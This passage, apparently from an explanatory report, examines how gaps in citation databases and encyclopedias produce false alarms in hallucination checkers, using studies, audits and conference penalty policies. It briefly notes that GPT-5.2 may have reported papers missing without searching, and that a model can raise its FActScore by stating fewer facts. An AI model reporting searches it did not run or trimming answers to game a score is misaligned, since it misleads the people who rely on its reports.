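Coverage varies by field, so a database that covers 98% of works overall can be missing much more than 2% of the works in a particular field. Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2020, *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*) collected about 3 million citations to highly cited papers and counted how many each of the six sources had found. Web of Science, a subscription index that selects the journals it covers, found 72% of the citations in chemistry and materials science but only 25% in the humanities.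 Google Scholar, which gathers anything on the web that looks academic, found 90% and 87% respectively.

Small journals and those outside the richest countries are also more likely to be missing. *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals* (2024) explains that Web of Science and its rival Scopus developed around subscription journals and often lag in covering free ones. Web of Science indexes 1.2% of the journals that use Open Journal Systems, a free publishing program, while Scopus indexes 7.2% and the open index OpenAlex 63.8%, according to an earlier study cited in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024). Recent and unpublished work is often missing too. Xu and colleagues suspect that a few of the citations they could not trace refer to real papers that are internal or restricted.

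Language models tend to make errors in some of the same areas where databases have gaps. In the experiment with 13 models, the share of invalid citations rose from 28% for works supposedly published in 2000 to 99% for 2025. Across 40 fields of computer science, the average share ranged from 29% in language processing to 80% in digital libraries. The works that the models repeatedly cited correctly were famous. Slow indexing could explain a little of the rise by year, because the labels came from the checker, but when people checked 400 of the flagged citations, only 3 were real works with poor indexing.

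Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 references are to well-known works, with 99.5% coverage, and 2,000 are to recent or obscure works, with 92% coverage. Average coverage is still 98%. The table shows why the overlap matters by comparing what happens when the 50 fabrications cluster in the second group with what happens when they are spread evenly.

| | Real works with no match | Fabrications if clustered | Fabricated share of no-match results | Fabrications if even | Fabricated share of no-match results |
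|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | about 40 | 10 | 20% | 40 | 50% |
| Recent or obscure works | about 160 | 40 | 20% | 10 | 6% |

In both cases, about four-fifths of the false alarms fall on one-fifth of the references, so they mostly affect people who cite regional journals or last month's preprints. If fabrications are spread evenly, the checker could reasonably ignore a no-match result on an obscure work, since only 6% of those results are correct. If fabrications cluster among obscure works, ignoring those results would let through 40 of the 50 fabrications. The checker then needs better evidence about obscure works, because changing how it uses the existing evidence won't help much.

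The c in the formula is therefore coverage of the works that appear in the outputs, which can differ greatly from coverage of all works. Only 0.4% of the references in the conference papers Xu and colleagues checked scored at or below the matching threshold, presumably because such papers mostly cite well-indexed research. The same tool would probably do much worse on a history thesis. With a deny-list, the barred people missing from the list may be the most active. If 40 of the 50 attempted payments to barred recipients involve people for whom coverage is 92%, and the other 10 involve people for whom it is 99.5%, about three payments go through instead of one.

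### What a second store adds

An obvious remedy is to search another store whenever the first returns nothing. If two stores have coverage c₁ and c₂ and their gaps are independent, together they cover

1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

so two indexes with 90% coverage would reach 99%. Real indexes fall well short of this because they tend to miss the same things.

A second database fills fewer of the first one's gaps than its overall coverage suggests. Of the 3,073,351 citations that Martín-Martín and colleagues found in at least one of six sources, Scopus had 57% and Web of Science had 49%. If the two databases' coverage were independent, together they would have had 78%, but they had 60%. Web of Science had only about 9% of the citations that Scopus lacked, and that is the coverage a checker gets by turning to it after an unsuccessful search of Scopus.

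Reference databases can overlap almost completely. COCI, an index built from the open reference lists that publishers deposit with Crossref, found 852,413 citations, but only 9,171 of them were missing from a merged list of four other sources. One of the four, Dimensions, also drew heavily on Crossref. Google Scholar then added about 800,000 more. A second database is most useful if it was built differently from the first, and its size is a poor guide to how much it will add.

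A second store also gives a fabricated reference another chance to match a record. If each store independently matches 10% of fabrications by accident, using both will pass 19% of them, or almost 10 of the 50 instead of 5. Google Scholar is the clearest example of this trade-off because it collects almost everything, which gives it both wide coverage and records of works that nobody wrote. With a deny-list, a second store blocks more barred recipients but also more innocent ones.

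*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of citations in computing education research, searched Semantic Scholar for the titles of 904 references that automatic matching had not linked to a publication. It classed a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches also failed and the reference contained demonstrably false details. This avoids most false alarms but misses any fabricated reference too vague to disprove.

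### Estimating coverage from a test sample

These formulas all need a value for c. The simplest way to get one is to run items that are known to be good through the checker and count how many match. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, did this with five citation checkers and 71 references that they had verified by hand. This estimates c(1 − f), the chance of finding a real work, which is what the formula needs. To tell gaps in the store from failed lookups, someone has to search the store by hand for each unmatched item and see whether its record is there.

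Establishing high coverage takes a large sample. If all n items match, the true share of failures could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A perfect score on 71 references would only show that the checker finds at least 96% of real works. Supporting a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000 references with no failures.

The source of the sample matters just as much. A sample drawn from the store itself will make coverage look perfect, and one drawn from a similar store will overstate it. Scopus had 92% of the citations that Web of Science had, so a tester who took known-good items from Web of Science would have greatly overestimated Scopus's coverage. A better sample comes from outside the indexes, such as from the reading lists of people in the field, and has the same mix of dates, languages and subjects as the outputs to be checked.

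### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture estimates the number of items that exist, including those that neither of two stores holds. It comes from ecology. In an example that Razniewski and colleagues give, a biologist marks 7 fish, returns them to the pond and finds the next day that 40% of a new catch have marks. The 7 fish are then probably about 40% of the population, which makes roughly 17 in total. For two stores with n₁ and n₂ items, of which n₁₂ are in both, the estimate is

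N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

and the coverage of the first store is n₁/N, which equals n₁₂/n₂. The second store is in effect a test sample for the first.

Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, estimated the size of Google Scholar, which did not publish a figure, from its overlap with a rival index, Microsoft Academic Search. They picked 150 well-cited papers and collected the works citing them from both indexes. Microsoft's index had 41.8% of the citing works that Google Scholar had found. It held about 47.8 million English documents, so they estimated the total on the web at 47.8 / 0.418, or about 114 million. They put Google Scholar's coverage at 87%.

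The method assumes that the two stores collect items independently and that every item is equally likely to be captured, a condition that *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states explicitly. It also needs a fixed population and accurate matching between the stores. Khabsa and Giles call their total a lower bound because a document in one search engine is more likely than average to be in the other. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimated total is too small and the estimated coverage is too high. Failed matches have the opposite effect because they make the overlap look smaller than it is.

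The error from dependence can be huge. Web of Science and Scopus had 1,389,549 citations in common in Martín-Martín and colleagues' data, so the formula gives

1,503,657 × 1,738,573 / 1,389,549 ≈ 1.88 million

citations in total. The six sources actually found 3.07 million, and there must be others that none of them found. Capture–recapture would put Scopus's coverage at 92% when it was at most 57%, so a checker that used the estimate would think that Scopus lacked 8% of the citations when it lacked at least 43%.

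The method has done better elsewhere. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) applied it to two 2007 literature reviews on finding communities in networks and estimated a total close to the number of relevant papers in a larger 2010 review. This is a weak test, though, because the later review could have missed the same obscure papers as the earlier ones.

### Estimates from edit histories

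A store that many volunteers edit can supply repeated samples of its own. Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, treated each month's edits to Wikidata, a free database of facts, as a new catch. One of their estimators is

N = D / (1 − s/n)

where D is the number of items of some kind in the store, n the number of observations and s the number of items observed exactly once. If there are 300 items, 1,000 observations and 100 items seen only once, the estimate is 300 / 0.9, or about 333. Many items seen only once suggest that there are more to come.

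They compared such estimates with totals from outside sources. Wikidata had 6,256 of the Czech Republic's 6,258 municipalities, and the estimates converged on the right number. It had only 63 of Mexico's 93 cathedrals, but the estimator above settled within about 2% of 63, as if the list were nearly complete. Volunteers kept editing the existing entries, and the method cannot detect cathedrals that no one has added. Bulk imports cause the opposite error, because they add many items seen only once, which makes some estimators overshoot.

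### Published figures

The table gives some published estimates. It also gives the factor 1/(1 − c), by which finding no match multiplies the odds that an item is wrong, assuming the lookup works perfectly. DBpedia is a knowledge base built from Wikipedia.

| Store and type of item | Coverage | Factor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, Czech municipalities (2018) | 99.97% | about 3,100 | Luggen and colleagues |
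| Google Scholar, English documents on the web (2013) | 87% | 7.7 | Khabsa and Giles |
| Wikidata, volcanoes (2018) | 85% | 6.6 | Luggen and colleagues |
| Web of Science, citations in chemistry and materials (2019) | 72% | 3.6 | Martín-Martín and colleagues |
| Wikidata, mountains (2018) | 44% | 1.8 | Luggen and colleagues |
| Web of Science, citations in the humanities (2019) | 25% | 1.3 | Martín-Martín and colleagues |
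| DBpedia, statements extracted from Wikipedia | 18% | 1.2 | Razniewski and colleagues |

These figures are rough, and the Web of Science ones could be wrong in either direction. The figures leave out citations that none of the six sources found, which makes coverage look too high. But a source can also miss a citation because it has the citing paper without its reference list, which makes its coverage of papers look too low. Missing reference lists are common. *OpenAlex* (2025), a study of that index, describes a comparison in which OpenAlex had 586 million references and Scopus had 727 million for the same 16.8 million publications.

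In the table, Wikidata covers almost all municipalities but less than half of mountains, so a single coverage figure for all of Wikidata would be nearly meaningless. A checker should estimate c separately for each type of claim.

A no match is the weakest evidence of an error when the claim is a general fact. With 18% coverage, it raises a 10% chance that the claim is false to only 12%. Razniewski and colleagues report that 42% of the statements extracted from Wikipedia could not be expressed in DBpedia's format, so adding more data would not fill those gaps. Boylan, Mangla and colleagues (2024) explain in *KGValidator* that the usual scoring of programs that predict missing facts counts a correct prediction, such as a book that James Joyce really wrote, as an error if the test data lacks it.

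## Real sources reported as missing: evidence from citation checkers

When a citation checker finds no match, a person can often show that the result is wrong by finding the paper. This lets researchers measure how many no-match results are wrong, and the number can be very high. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) reported that 939 citations in 50 survey papers about AI, or 17.0%, led to no identifiable work, and called them "phantoms". A revised version of the paper, however, put the share of fabricated references at only 0.14%.

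### From 17% to 0.14%

Version 1 of the paper, from January 2026, covered 5,514 citations. A program looked in each one for a DOI or an identifier from arXiv, a free online repository of research papers. If the identifier led to a page, the citation counted as valid. Otherwise the program searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar for the title and scored the best candidate from 0 to 100. A score of 85 or more made the citation valid. A score between 50 and 85 made it "sloppy", meaning a real paper with faulty details, and anything lower made it a phantom. The program set aside 1,780 citations, almost a third of the total, as inconclusive.

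Version 1 already attributed 737 of the 939 phantoms to garbled text and only 48 to pure invention, yet it treated all 939 as evidence that the literature was decaying. It projected that if each generation of surveys lost 17% of its good citations, half would be gone in fewer than four generations. It also described 17% as a likely underestimate, since the total would be 26.7% if 30% of the inconclusive citations were also invalid.

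İlter's revised version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references, or 0.14%. The original figure of 17%, if read as a fabrication rate, was about 120 times too high. The paper's abstract page on arXiv now gives the corrected result, but PDFs of version 1 with the outdated figure are still in circulation.

### How a checker loses a real paper

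Much of the damage happens before the search starts. A PDF stores the position of each character on the page but may not store the spaces between words, so a title can come out as one long word. To catch such cases, Version 1 counted spaces, which make up about 15% to 18% of ordinary English text, and set aside any citation with less than 10%. A citation that had lost only a few spaces could still pass this filter and be searched in its damaged form.

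Extraction can also cut identifiers short. In 29 cases the program extracted a DOI that ended after the first two letters of "arXiv", and in four others the DOI ended just after the year. Shortened DOIs don't resolve, so the program counted them as broken links, which the abstract of version 1 described as hallucinated identifiers. Chris Graf, research integrity director at the publisher Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that simple tools also produce false alarms because authors write references in many different ways and often leave out the DOI.

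Damaged text then does badly in the comparison. The score in version 1 was

similarity = 100 × (1 − d / L)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other, and L is the length of the longer string. Suppose the Okafor paper is real and in the index, but the extraction program fails to separate its title from the rest of the reference. The title has 39 characters and the whole reference has 96, so turning one into the other takes 57 changes. The score is 100 × (1 − 57/96), or about 41, which makes the paper a phantom even though every character of the reference is correct. The 737 phantoms with garbled text had an average score of 36.8.

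Lowering the threshold to 40 would make the checker accept the Okafor paper, but it would also accept more invented papers. The made-up title "Seasonal drift in tidal river sensors" is 14 changes away from the Okafor title and scores 64, so version 1 would have classed it as a real paper with sloppy details. Because the invented title scores higher than the real reference, no threshold on this score can accept the real one and reject the invented one. The checker needs cleaner text or other details to compare.

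### Real titles with invented authors

Many fabricated references are partly real, so the obvious detail to add to a title search is the list of authors. İlter found nine chimeric references, which combine the subject of a real work with invented authors. A title search passes these because it finds the real work, or one very like it, and comparing authors caught only two of the nine.

A weighted score can lead to the same mistake. Under the formula applied earlier to the Okafor citation, a reference with the right title, year and journal but no correct author scores 0.80, just below the 0.85 threshold for counting as existing. If half the authors are right, the score rises to 0.90 and the reference passes. According to Fortune (2026), the commercial checker GPTZero has found real papers cited with up to five invented authors added.

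In *Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing education research, 17 of the 30 hallucinated references were hybrids of this kind. All 17 had at least one invented author, and seven of them also had at least one correct author. A checker that compared only titles would probably have missed more than half of the fabrications.

The same audit also compared authors. The auditors matched references by title or DOI to the complete digital library of the ACM, a society that publishes computing research. Their program found 1,278 matched references whose authors seemed to differ from ACM's record. In 450 of these, the program had picked the wrong record, usually because a blog post or another publisher's paper had a similar title. Two people checked the other 828 by hand. In 229 cases, the printed paper was right but ACM's stored copy of its reference list was wrong. For example, the author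 name Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar" in the stored copy. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were committee reports, which people cite in many ways. The most common real author error was leaving out names, which is careless but seldom a sign that the reference was invented.

The auditors found no match in ACM's library for 65% of the 113,588 references in papers published since 2021, mainly because the library holds only what ACM publishes. The Semantic Scholar search described earlier covered 904 of these and left 239 without a match. Adding 225 author errors brought the number of candidates to 464. People then searched for each one online, and only the 30 hallucinated references remained. About 94% of the candidates were therefore false alarms, though some of those 434 may be invented references too vague to disprove.

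### Five checkers on the same references

Badalova and Mayr, of the German research institute GESIS, tested five checkers that anyone can download, whereas the audits discussed so far used purpose-built programs. They used 104 references from three documents and had verified by hand that 71 were sound and 33 had problems. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Checker | Problematic references missed (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
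|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 | 47% |

Even the most cautious checker flagged 28% of the real references. HalRef flagged 77 of the 104 references, and 31% of its flags were right. Since 32% of all the references had problems, picking 77 at random would have been about as accurate.

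Missing records do not seem to be the main cause of false alarms. HalluCiteChecker searches only three collections, centred on computing, mathematics and physics, yet it flagged the fewest real references. Hallucinator searches at least nine sources and flagged 28 real references. If missing records caused most of the false alarms, the checker with the fewest sources should have done worse. But HalluCiteChecker may be more lenient, as its 15 misses suggest. Badalova and Mayr list limited coverage, faulty PDF extraction, sensitivity to formatting, limits on database access and wrongly configured components as causes, but do not say how many false alarms each one produced.

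The test is too small to rank the checkers. One document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references, so a quirk in its formatting could have changed all the results. RefChecker's single miss is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 16%. "Problematic" references include not only fabricated ones but also those with wrong DOIs, mismatched journals or errors about whether a paper has been published. A checker that only tests whether a work exists is not designed to catch some of these errors.

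### Clean references and messy ones

A much larger test found similar false-alarm rates for some checkers and far lower rates for others. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared their own checker with GPTZero and several general-purpose language models. One set of genuine references was copied from clean bibliographic records, and another set came from real manuscripts and public preprint sites.

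| Checker | Clean genuine references flagged (of 3,586) | Genuine references from real papers flagged (of 2,889) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 1,379 (48%) |
| GPTZero | 623 (17%) | 1,358 (47%) |
| CiteAudit | 136 (4%) | 149 (5%) |

GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, made no false alarms on clean references but wrongly flagged almost half of the messy ones. Anyone who tested it only on clean references would have thought it safe for authors. Shi and colleagues noticed that such models did not reliably search even when told to, so GPT-5.2 may have reported some papers missing without searching for them.

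CiteAudit's false alarms may come partly from its strict rule. It compares the title, authors, identifier, venue and year, and labels the citation fake if any of them conflicts with the evidence. If each of the five comparisons wrongly failed for 1% of real references, independently of the others, about 5% of real references (1 − 0.99⁵) would fail at least one. CiteAudit reduces this problem by allowing for variant names and for preprints that later appear in a journal.

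Shi and colleagues built both the checker and the test, and they labelled a reference real only if all its main fields were correct, which is close to their checker's own rule. This could make rivals look worse at catching fakes, because a rival that ignores a wrong year would miss a reference that the test counts as fake. The labelling rule does not explain the false alarms, because every reference labelled real was correct in its main fields. In an earlier version of the results, reported in The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, CiteAudit caught all 467 fakes from real papers and rejected 100 genuine citations. In the revised paper, it misses 23 fakes and rejects 149 genuine citations.

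### Estimating a rate without judging single references

Someone who only wants to know how common fabrications are can avoid many of these errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who do not label any individual reference as hallucinated, first removed non-academic entries and re-extracted faulty titles, which cut the share of unmatched references from 4.9% to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the remaining unmatched references and kept only those missing there too.

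Some of the references still unmatched at that point are real papers. To allow for them, Zhao and colleagues use the period before language models were common as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly steady until late 2022, and in those years it must have come almost entirely from ordinary faults such as bad formatting and unindexed works. They count only the excess over that level as hallucinated. For example, if 1.0% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% do now, the estimated hallucination rate is 0.4%, not the 1.4% an auditor would report by counting every unmatched reference as a fabrication. A given unmatched reference would now have a 29% chance (0.4/1.4) of being hallucinated.

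By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. If the trends held for the rest of the year, the four collections in the study would have gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

The method assumes that ordinary faults stayed as common as before, which could be wrong. If authors now cite more blog posts, software and other sources that indexes leave out, the unmatched share would rise even without invented references. The cleaning step should remove many of these sources, but probably not all. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that language models are responsible. All four collections show the rise, although their references were extracted in different ways, and arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-written text have higher rates (a correlation of 0.44). A change in what the indexes cover would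 not obviously produce that pattern.

The estimate also leaves out real titles with invented authors, because the search checks only titles. Nor can an editor use it to decide about a single paper, since a 29% chance that a reference is invented may justify looking for the reference but doesn't justify punishing the author.

### Requiring more than one failure

Auditors need a stricter test before calling a particular reference fabricated. Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University, whose audit appeared in *The Lancet*, started with biomedical references that had a DOI or a PubMed number. According to CIDRAP, their system fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference. If the two didn't match, and filters for common false alarms didn't explain the mismatch, the system searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted the reference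 as fabricated only if none of the four searches found the work.

The system flagged a reference only if its record was missing and its identifier led to a record for something else. It flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references. Its precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven flags was wrong.

The strict test finds far fewer fabrications than the baseline method. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues counted 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They had verified an average of about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues had estimated 0.27% for PubMed Central a few months earlier, about 20 times as much, although both audits drew on that archive. Part of the difference is that Topaz and colleagues could not test the roughly 28 million references without an identifier, and invented references may well lack one. The higher estimate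 may also include real papers that were not matched. The true rate is probably between the two estimates, but neither audit is enough to place it more precisely.

RefChecker, the tool that Russinovich and colleagues built for their audit of conference papers, checks several bibliographic databases and then searches the web for any citation it has not resolved. The web search can find a thesis or technical report that no index holds. It can also help when the database search has picked the wrong paper. According to PyPI's *RefChecker*, the tool's page on an index of Python software, if the web search finds a more likely source than the first match, the tool compares the citation with that source before classifying the citation as a mistake or a hallucination.

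Russinovich and colleagues count a reference as hallucinated only if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong, and they ignore differences in year or venue. By that definition, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, had at least two likely hallucinated references. This is hard to reconcile with the GESIS test, where RefChecker flagged half of the real references. The most likely explanation is that the two teams counted different things. RefChecker also reports minor errors and warnings, and Badalova and Mayr may have counted these as flags. If so, the tool's false-alarm rate depends heavily on which of its messages the user takes to mean that a reference is hallucinated.

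### Penalties for authors

Ordinary review lets most fabricated citations through. Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv moderators missed 78.8% of non-existent citations in submissions. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained in the journal versions. Conferences have responded by running citation checkers themselves and rejecting papers based on the results.

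The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for its 2026 conference, a leading venue for research on language technology, because their final versions cited literature that did not exist. According to ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), a program called WisPaper flagged the citations, and senior members of the programme committee then reviewed each one to confirm that the work did not exist. One of the programme chairs, David Jurgens, had written HalRef. The organisers recommended that future conferences also run the check when authors first submit. ACL's executive later decided that the rejected papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

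EMNLP, another large conference in the field, moved the check to submission. *HalluCitation Matters* reported more than 100 papers with hallucinated citations at EMNLP's 2025 meeting. The conference's 2026 *Call for Main Conference Papers* warned that submissions with hallucinated citations might be rejected without review and that their authors might be barred from submitting. GPTZero, which supplied the checker, said that it would screen every reference, that senior committee members would examine those it flagged, and that a single "unverifiable" reference could lead to rejection and a two-year ban for the authors. EACL, the association's European conference, has adopted the same policy for 2027.

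When GPTZero scanned 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it flagged 90, and human reviewers confirmed a hallucinated reference in 50 of them. Without that review, the other 40 papers would have faced a false accusation. Fortune reports that a GPTZero staff member also verified every flagged citation in the company's later scan of NeurIPS papers.

A rule that rejects a paper for one bad reference can lead to wrongful rejections even when the reviewer is very accurate. Suppose the whole process, including the human check, wrongly rejects 1 in 10,000 real references. A paper with 60 real references then has about a 0.6% chance of rejection, and 5,000 honest submissions like it would produce about 30 wrongful rejections. Survey papers would face a higher risk because they cite more. Rejecting papers for "unverifiable" references adds to the risk, because a real report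 that exists only on paper, or on a website that has closed, may be impossible to verify.

EMNLP seems to have applied a narrower rule in practice. Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells a reference checker, summarises the conference's statement of 28 August. EMNLP rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors. Each submission had at least one reference whose title did not exist, or at least three in which half or more of the authors were wrong. Requiring three references with wrong authors makes sense because such errors are often innocent. The penalties were also lighter than the policy allowed. The authors could not enter the rejected papers in EMNLP 2026, and the organisers recommended further limits in 2027 only for the 35 authors with several rejected papers.

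Other venues treat a fabricated reference mainly as a sign that nobody checked what the AI wrote. ICLR rejects papers that make extensive, undisclosed use of language models, and names hallucinated references as a common result of such use. In 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, gave hallucinated references as an example of such evidence, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm any evidence moderators find before the ban applies. Authors can appeal, according to AI Directory, and after the ban they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted.

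There seems to be no public record of a conference wrongly rejecting a paper on these grounds, or of a successful appeal against an arXiv ban. This is mildly reassuring, because authors can usually prove that a source is real by producing it. But rejected submissions are normally confidential, and an author may prefer to correct the reference list and submit elsewhere rather than publicly dispute an accusation of fabrication. Neither ACL nor EMNLP appears to have published how many flagged references its reviewers cleared, which would show how often the software was wrong.

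## Claims checked against encyclopedias and statistical databases

A checker can look up a citation as a single item, but a biography or an economic briefing contains dozens of claims, usually some right and some wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. Their method, which many later systems have copied, splits the text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one separately.

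### Scoring an answer claim by claim

FActScore gives each answer the score

score = supported claims / all claims

A claim without support counts against the answer, whether the store contradicts it or has nothing on the subject.

Suppose an AI system writes a short biography of Ilse Marchetti, an invented Swiss engineer, and a checker compares its ten claims with her encyclopedia page.

| Claims in the biography | Encyclopedia page | Verdict with two labels | Verdict with three labels |
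|---|---|---|---|
| She was Swiss; was an engineer; came from Basel; studied in Zurich; designed the flood gates at Thun | Same details | 5 supported | 5 supported |
| She retired in 1994 | 1996 | 1 not supported | 1 refuted |
| She taught in Delft for a year; had two daughters; played the cello; received a medal from the city of Bern | Nothing | 4 not supported | 4 insufficient |

The score is 50%, so a reader who counts every unsupported claim as an error will conclude that half the biography is false. With three labels, the result is 50% supported, 10% refuted and 40% insufficient. Of the six claims that the page supports or refutes, five (83%) are right.

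The true figure depends on the other four claims. If Marchetti taught in Delft, had two daughters and played the cello, but never received a medal, eight of the ten claims are true. If the system invented all four, only five are true, but the checker gives the same verdicts in both cases.

More generally, if a share p of the claims is true, the store holds a share c of the true ones, and the lookup makes no mistakes, then

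score = p × c

If eight of ten claims are true and five of those eight appear on the page, the score is 0.8 × 5/8 = 0.5. The score depends on both the system's accuracy and the encyclopedia's coverage, so nobody can work out the accuracy from it without knowing c, the share of true claims that appear on the page.

A model can also get a higher score by stating fewer facts, as Min, Krishna and colleagues acknowledge. If the system left out the four claims that can't be checked against the page, its score would rise from 50% to 83%, even though three of them may be true.

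The splitting step affects the score too. According to *VERISCORE* (2024), FActScore extracts every statement, including those that nobody could verify. If the biography called Marchetti an inspiring teacher, that would become an eleventh claim with no support. SAFE, a later system, tries to remove irrelevant claims before checking, but *VERISCORE* found that it also removed some verifiable ones.

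### How checkers have treated silence

Five years before FActScore, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) distinguished claims that Wikipedia contradicts from claims it has too little information to settle. People wrote 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences, often altering the meaning. In a separate step, annotators used the introductions of Wikipedia pages to label each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". They gave the third label to 48,971 claims, or 26%.

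The guidelines required annotators to be cautious. For example, they were to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info", even though Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Under the closed-world rule, by contrast, Marie Curie's French citizenship was wrongly judged false.

"Not enough info" can also mean that the annotator did not find the evidence. The guidelines suggested spending no more than two or three minutes on a claim, and annotators found only 72% of the evidence that experts found without a time limit. The missed evidence probably changed few labels, since most of it was for claims with plenty of evidence, such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor". When Thorne and colleagues rechecked 227 examples, only 4 had the wrong label.

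FActScore went back to two labels, supported and unsupported. It defined its score as support from a chosen source, which is a narrower claim than truth, and tested it on biographies because Wikipedia covers people reasonably well. But it also described unsupported facts as errors. Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies and 71% of the facts in those from PerplexityAI, which searches the web.

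Min, Krishna and colleagues looked more closely at 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, and only 13 conflicted with a particular sentence in Wikipedia. In another seven cases, the article did not mention the fact. For example, the article on the actress Julia Faye did not list *Cleopatra* among her films, and the one on the actor Kang Ji-hwan did not mention him giving money to charity. They called these "page-level contradictions", often because they thought the article would have included the fact if it were true. This is an informal completeness statement, which is plausible for an actress's notable films but much less so for donations, since an article could easily leave them out.

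Annotators made mistakes on three more of the 30, typically because the fact was not on the person's own page. For example, an annotator missed Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul* because it was in the article about the newspaper. Most of the rest were opinions.

The same problem affects one of FActScore's best-known results, that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. ChatGPT probably invented more about obscure people, which lowers p. But obscure people tend to have shorter articles, which lowers c, and the score doesn't separate the two effects.

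One response to missing records was to search a larger source. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia. *VeriFact* (2025) checked about 22,600 facts from 200 answers twice, once against a fixed set of web pages and once with Google Search. More facts remained undecided when checked against the fixed pages.

*FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE made little difference. The number of supported claims per answer in the Wikipedia version had a correlation of 0.93 with the number in the original, and the number of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. These correlations only partly support the conclusion, because they can stay high even if Wikipedia leaves a few more claims unsupported in every answer.

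The other response was to bring back the third label, as *VERISCORE* did. But *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore as its main measure, still divides supported claims by all claims, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025). A claim that lacks evidence therefore lowers the score as much as a refuted one, even if the checker labels them differently. VeriScore combines this share with a measure of how many supported claims the answer contains, which discourages very short answers. A true claim that the search can't confirm doesn't raise that measure either.

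### A rule that silence never refutes

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, report the three results separately. They had language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked up to ten claims from each article in a sample against the full Wikipedia page on the article's subject. They used another model, GPT-4.1-nano, to judge the claims.

The judge's instructions allow "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that conflicts with the claim. If a claim says a school opened in 1920, a page that gives 1850 refutes it. If the page only mentions the school's location, the verdict is "insufficient". Saeed and Razniewski added this rule because a naive judge treats a missing mention as a refutation, which inflates the false-claim rate. A program also searches the judge's explanation of each refutation for phrases such as "does not mention",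 and changes the verdict to "insufficient" if it finds one. It changed 2.3% of the refutations.

The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The collection grew by following links from one article to the next, so articles further from the start tend to cover more obscure subjects.

| Articles checked | Evidence | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
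| One link from the start (10) | Wikipedia | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Six links from the start (102) | Wikipedia | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample (567) | Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random sample (779) | Selected websites | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Subjects with no Wikipedia page (311) | Selected websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

In the random sample checked against Wikipedia, 31.7% of claims would count as unsupported under a two-label score, about 26 times the share that Wikipedia contradicts. From one link to six, the supported share falls by 38 percentage points, while the refuted share stays at 2% or less. FActScore would have recorded this as a sharp drop in accuracy.

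These percentages leave out articles for which the checker had no evidence. Of the 1,000 subjects in the random sample, 433 had no Wikipedia page. For 122 of those, the websites had nothing usable either, and some of these subjects may not exist.

The refuted share is also less certain than one decimal place suggests. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 94% of the "insufficient" ones but only 82% of the refutations. People and the judge disagreed most about whether a page contradicts a claim or just fails to mention it. The "insufficient" group is so large that if one in 33 of its claims actually conflicted with the page, the refuted share would rise from 1.2% to about 2.1%.

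### A large store of statistics

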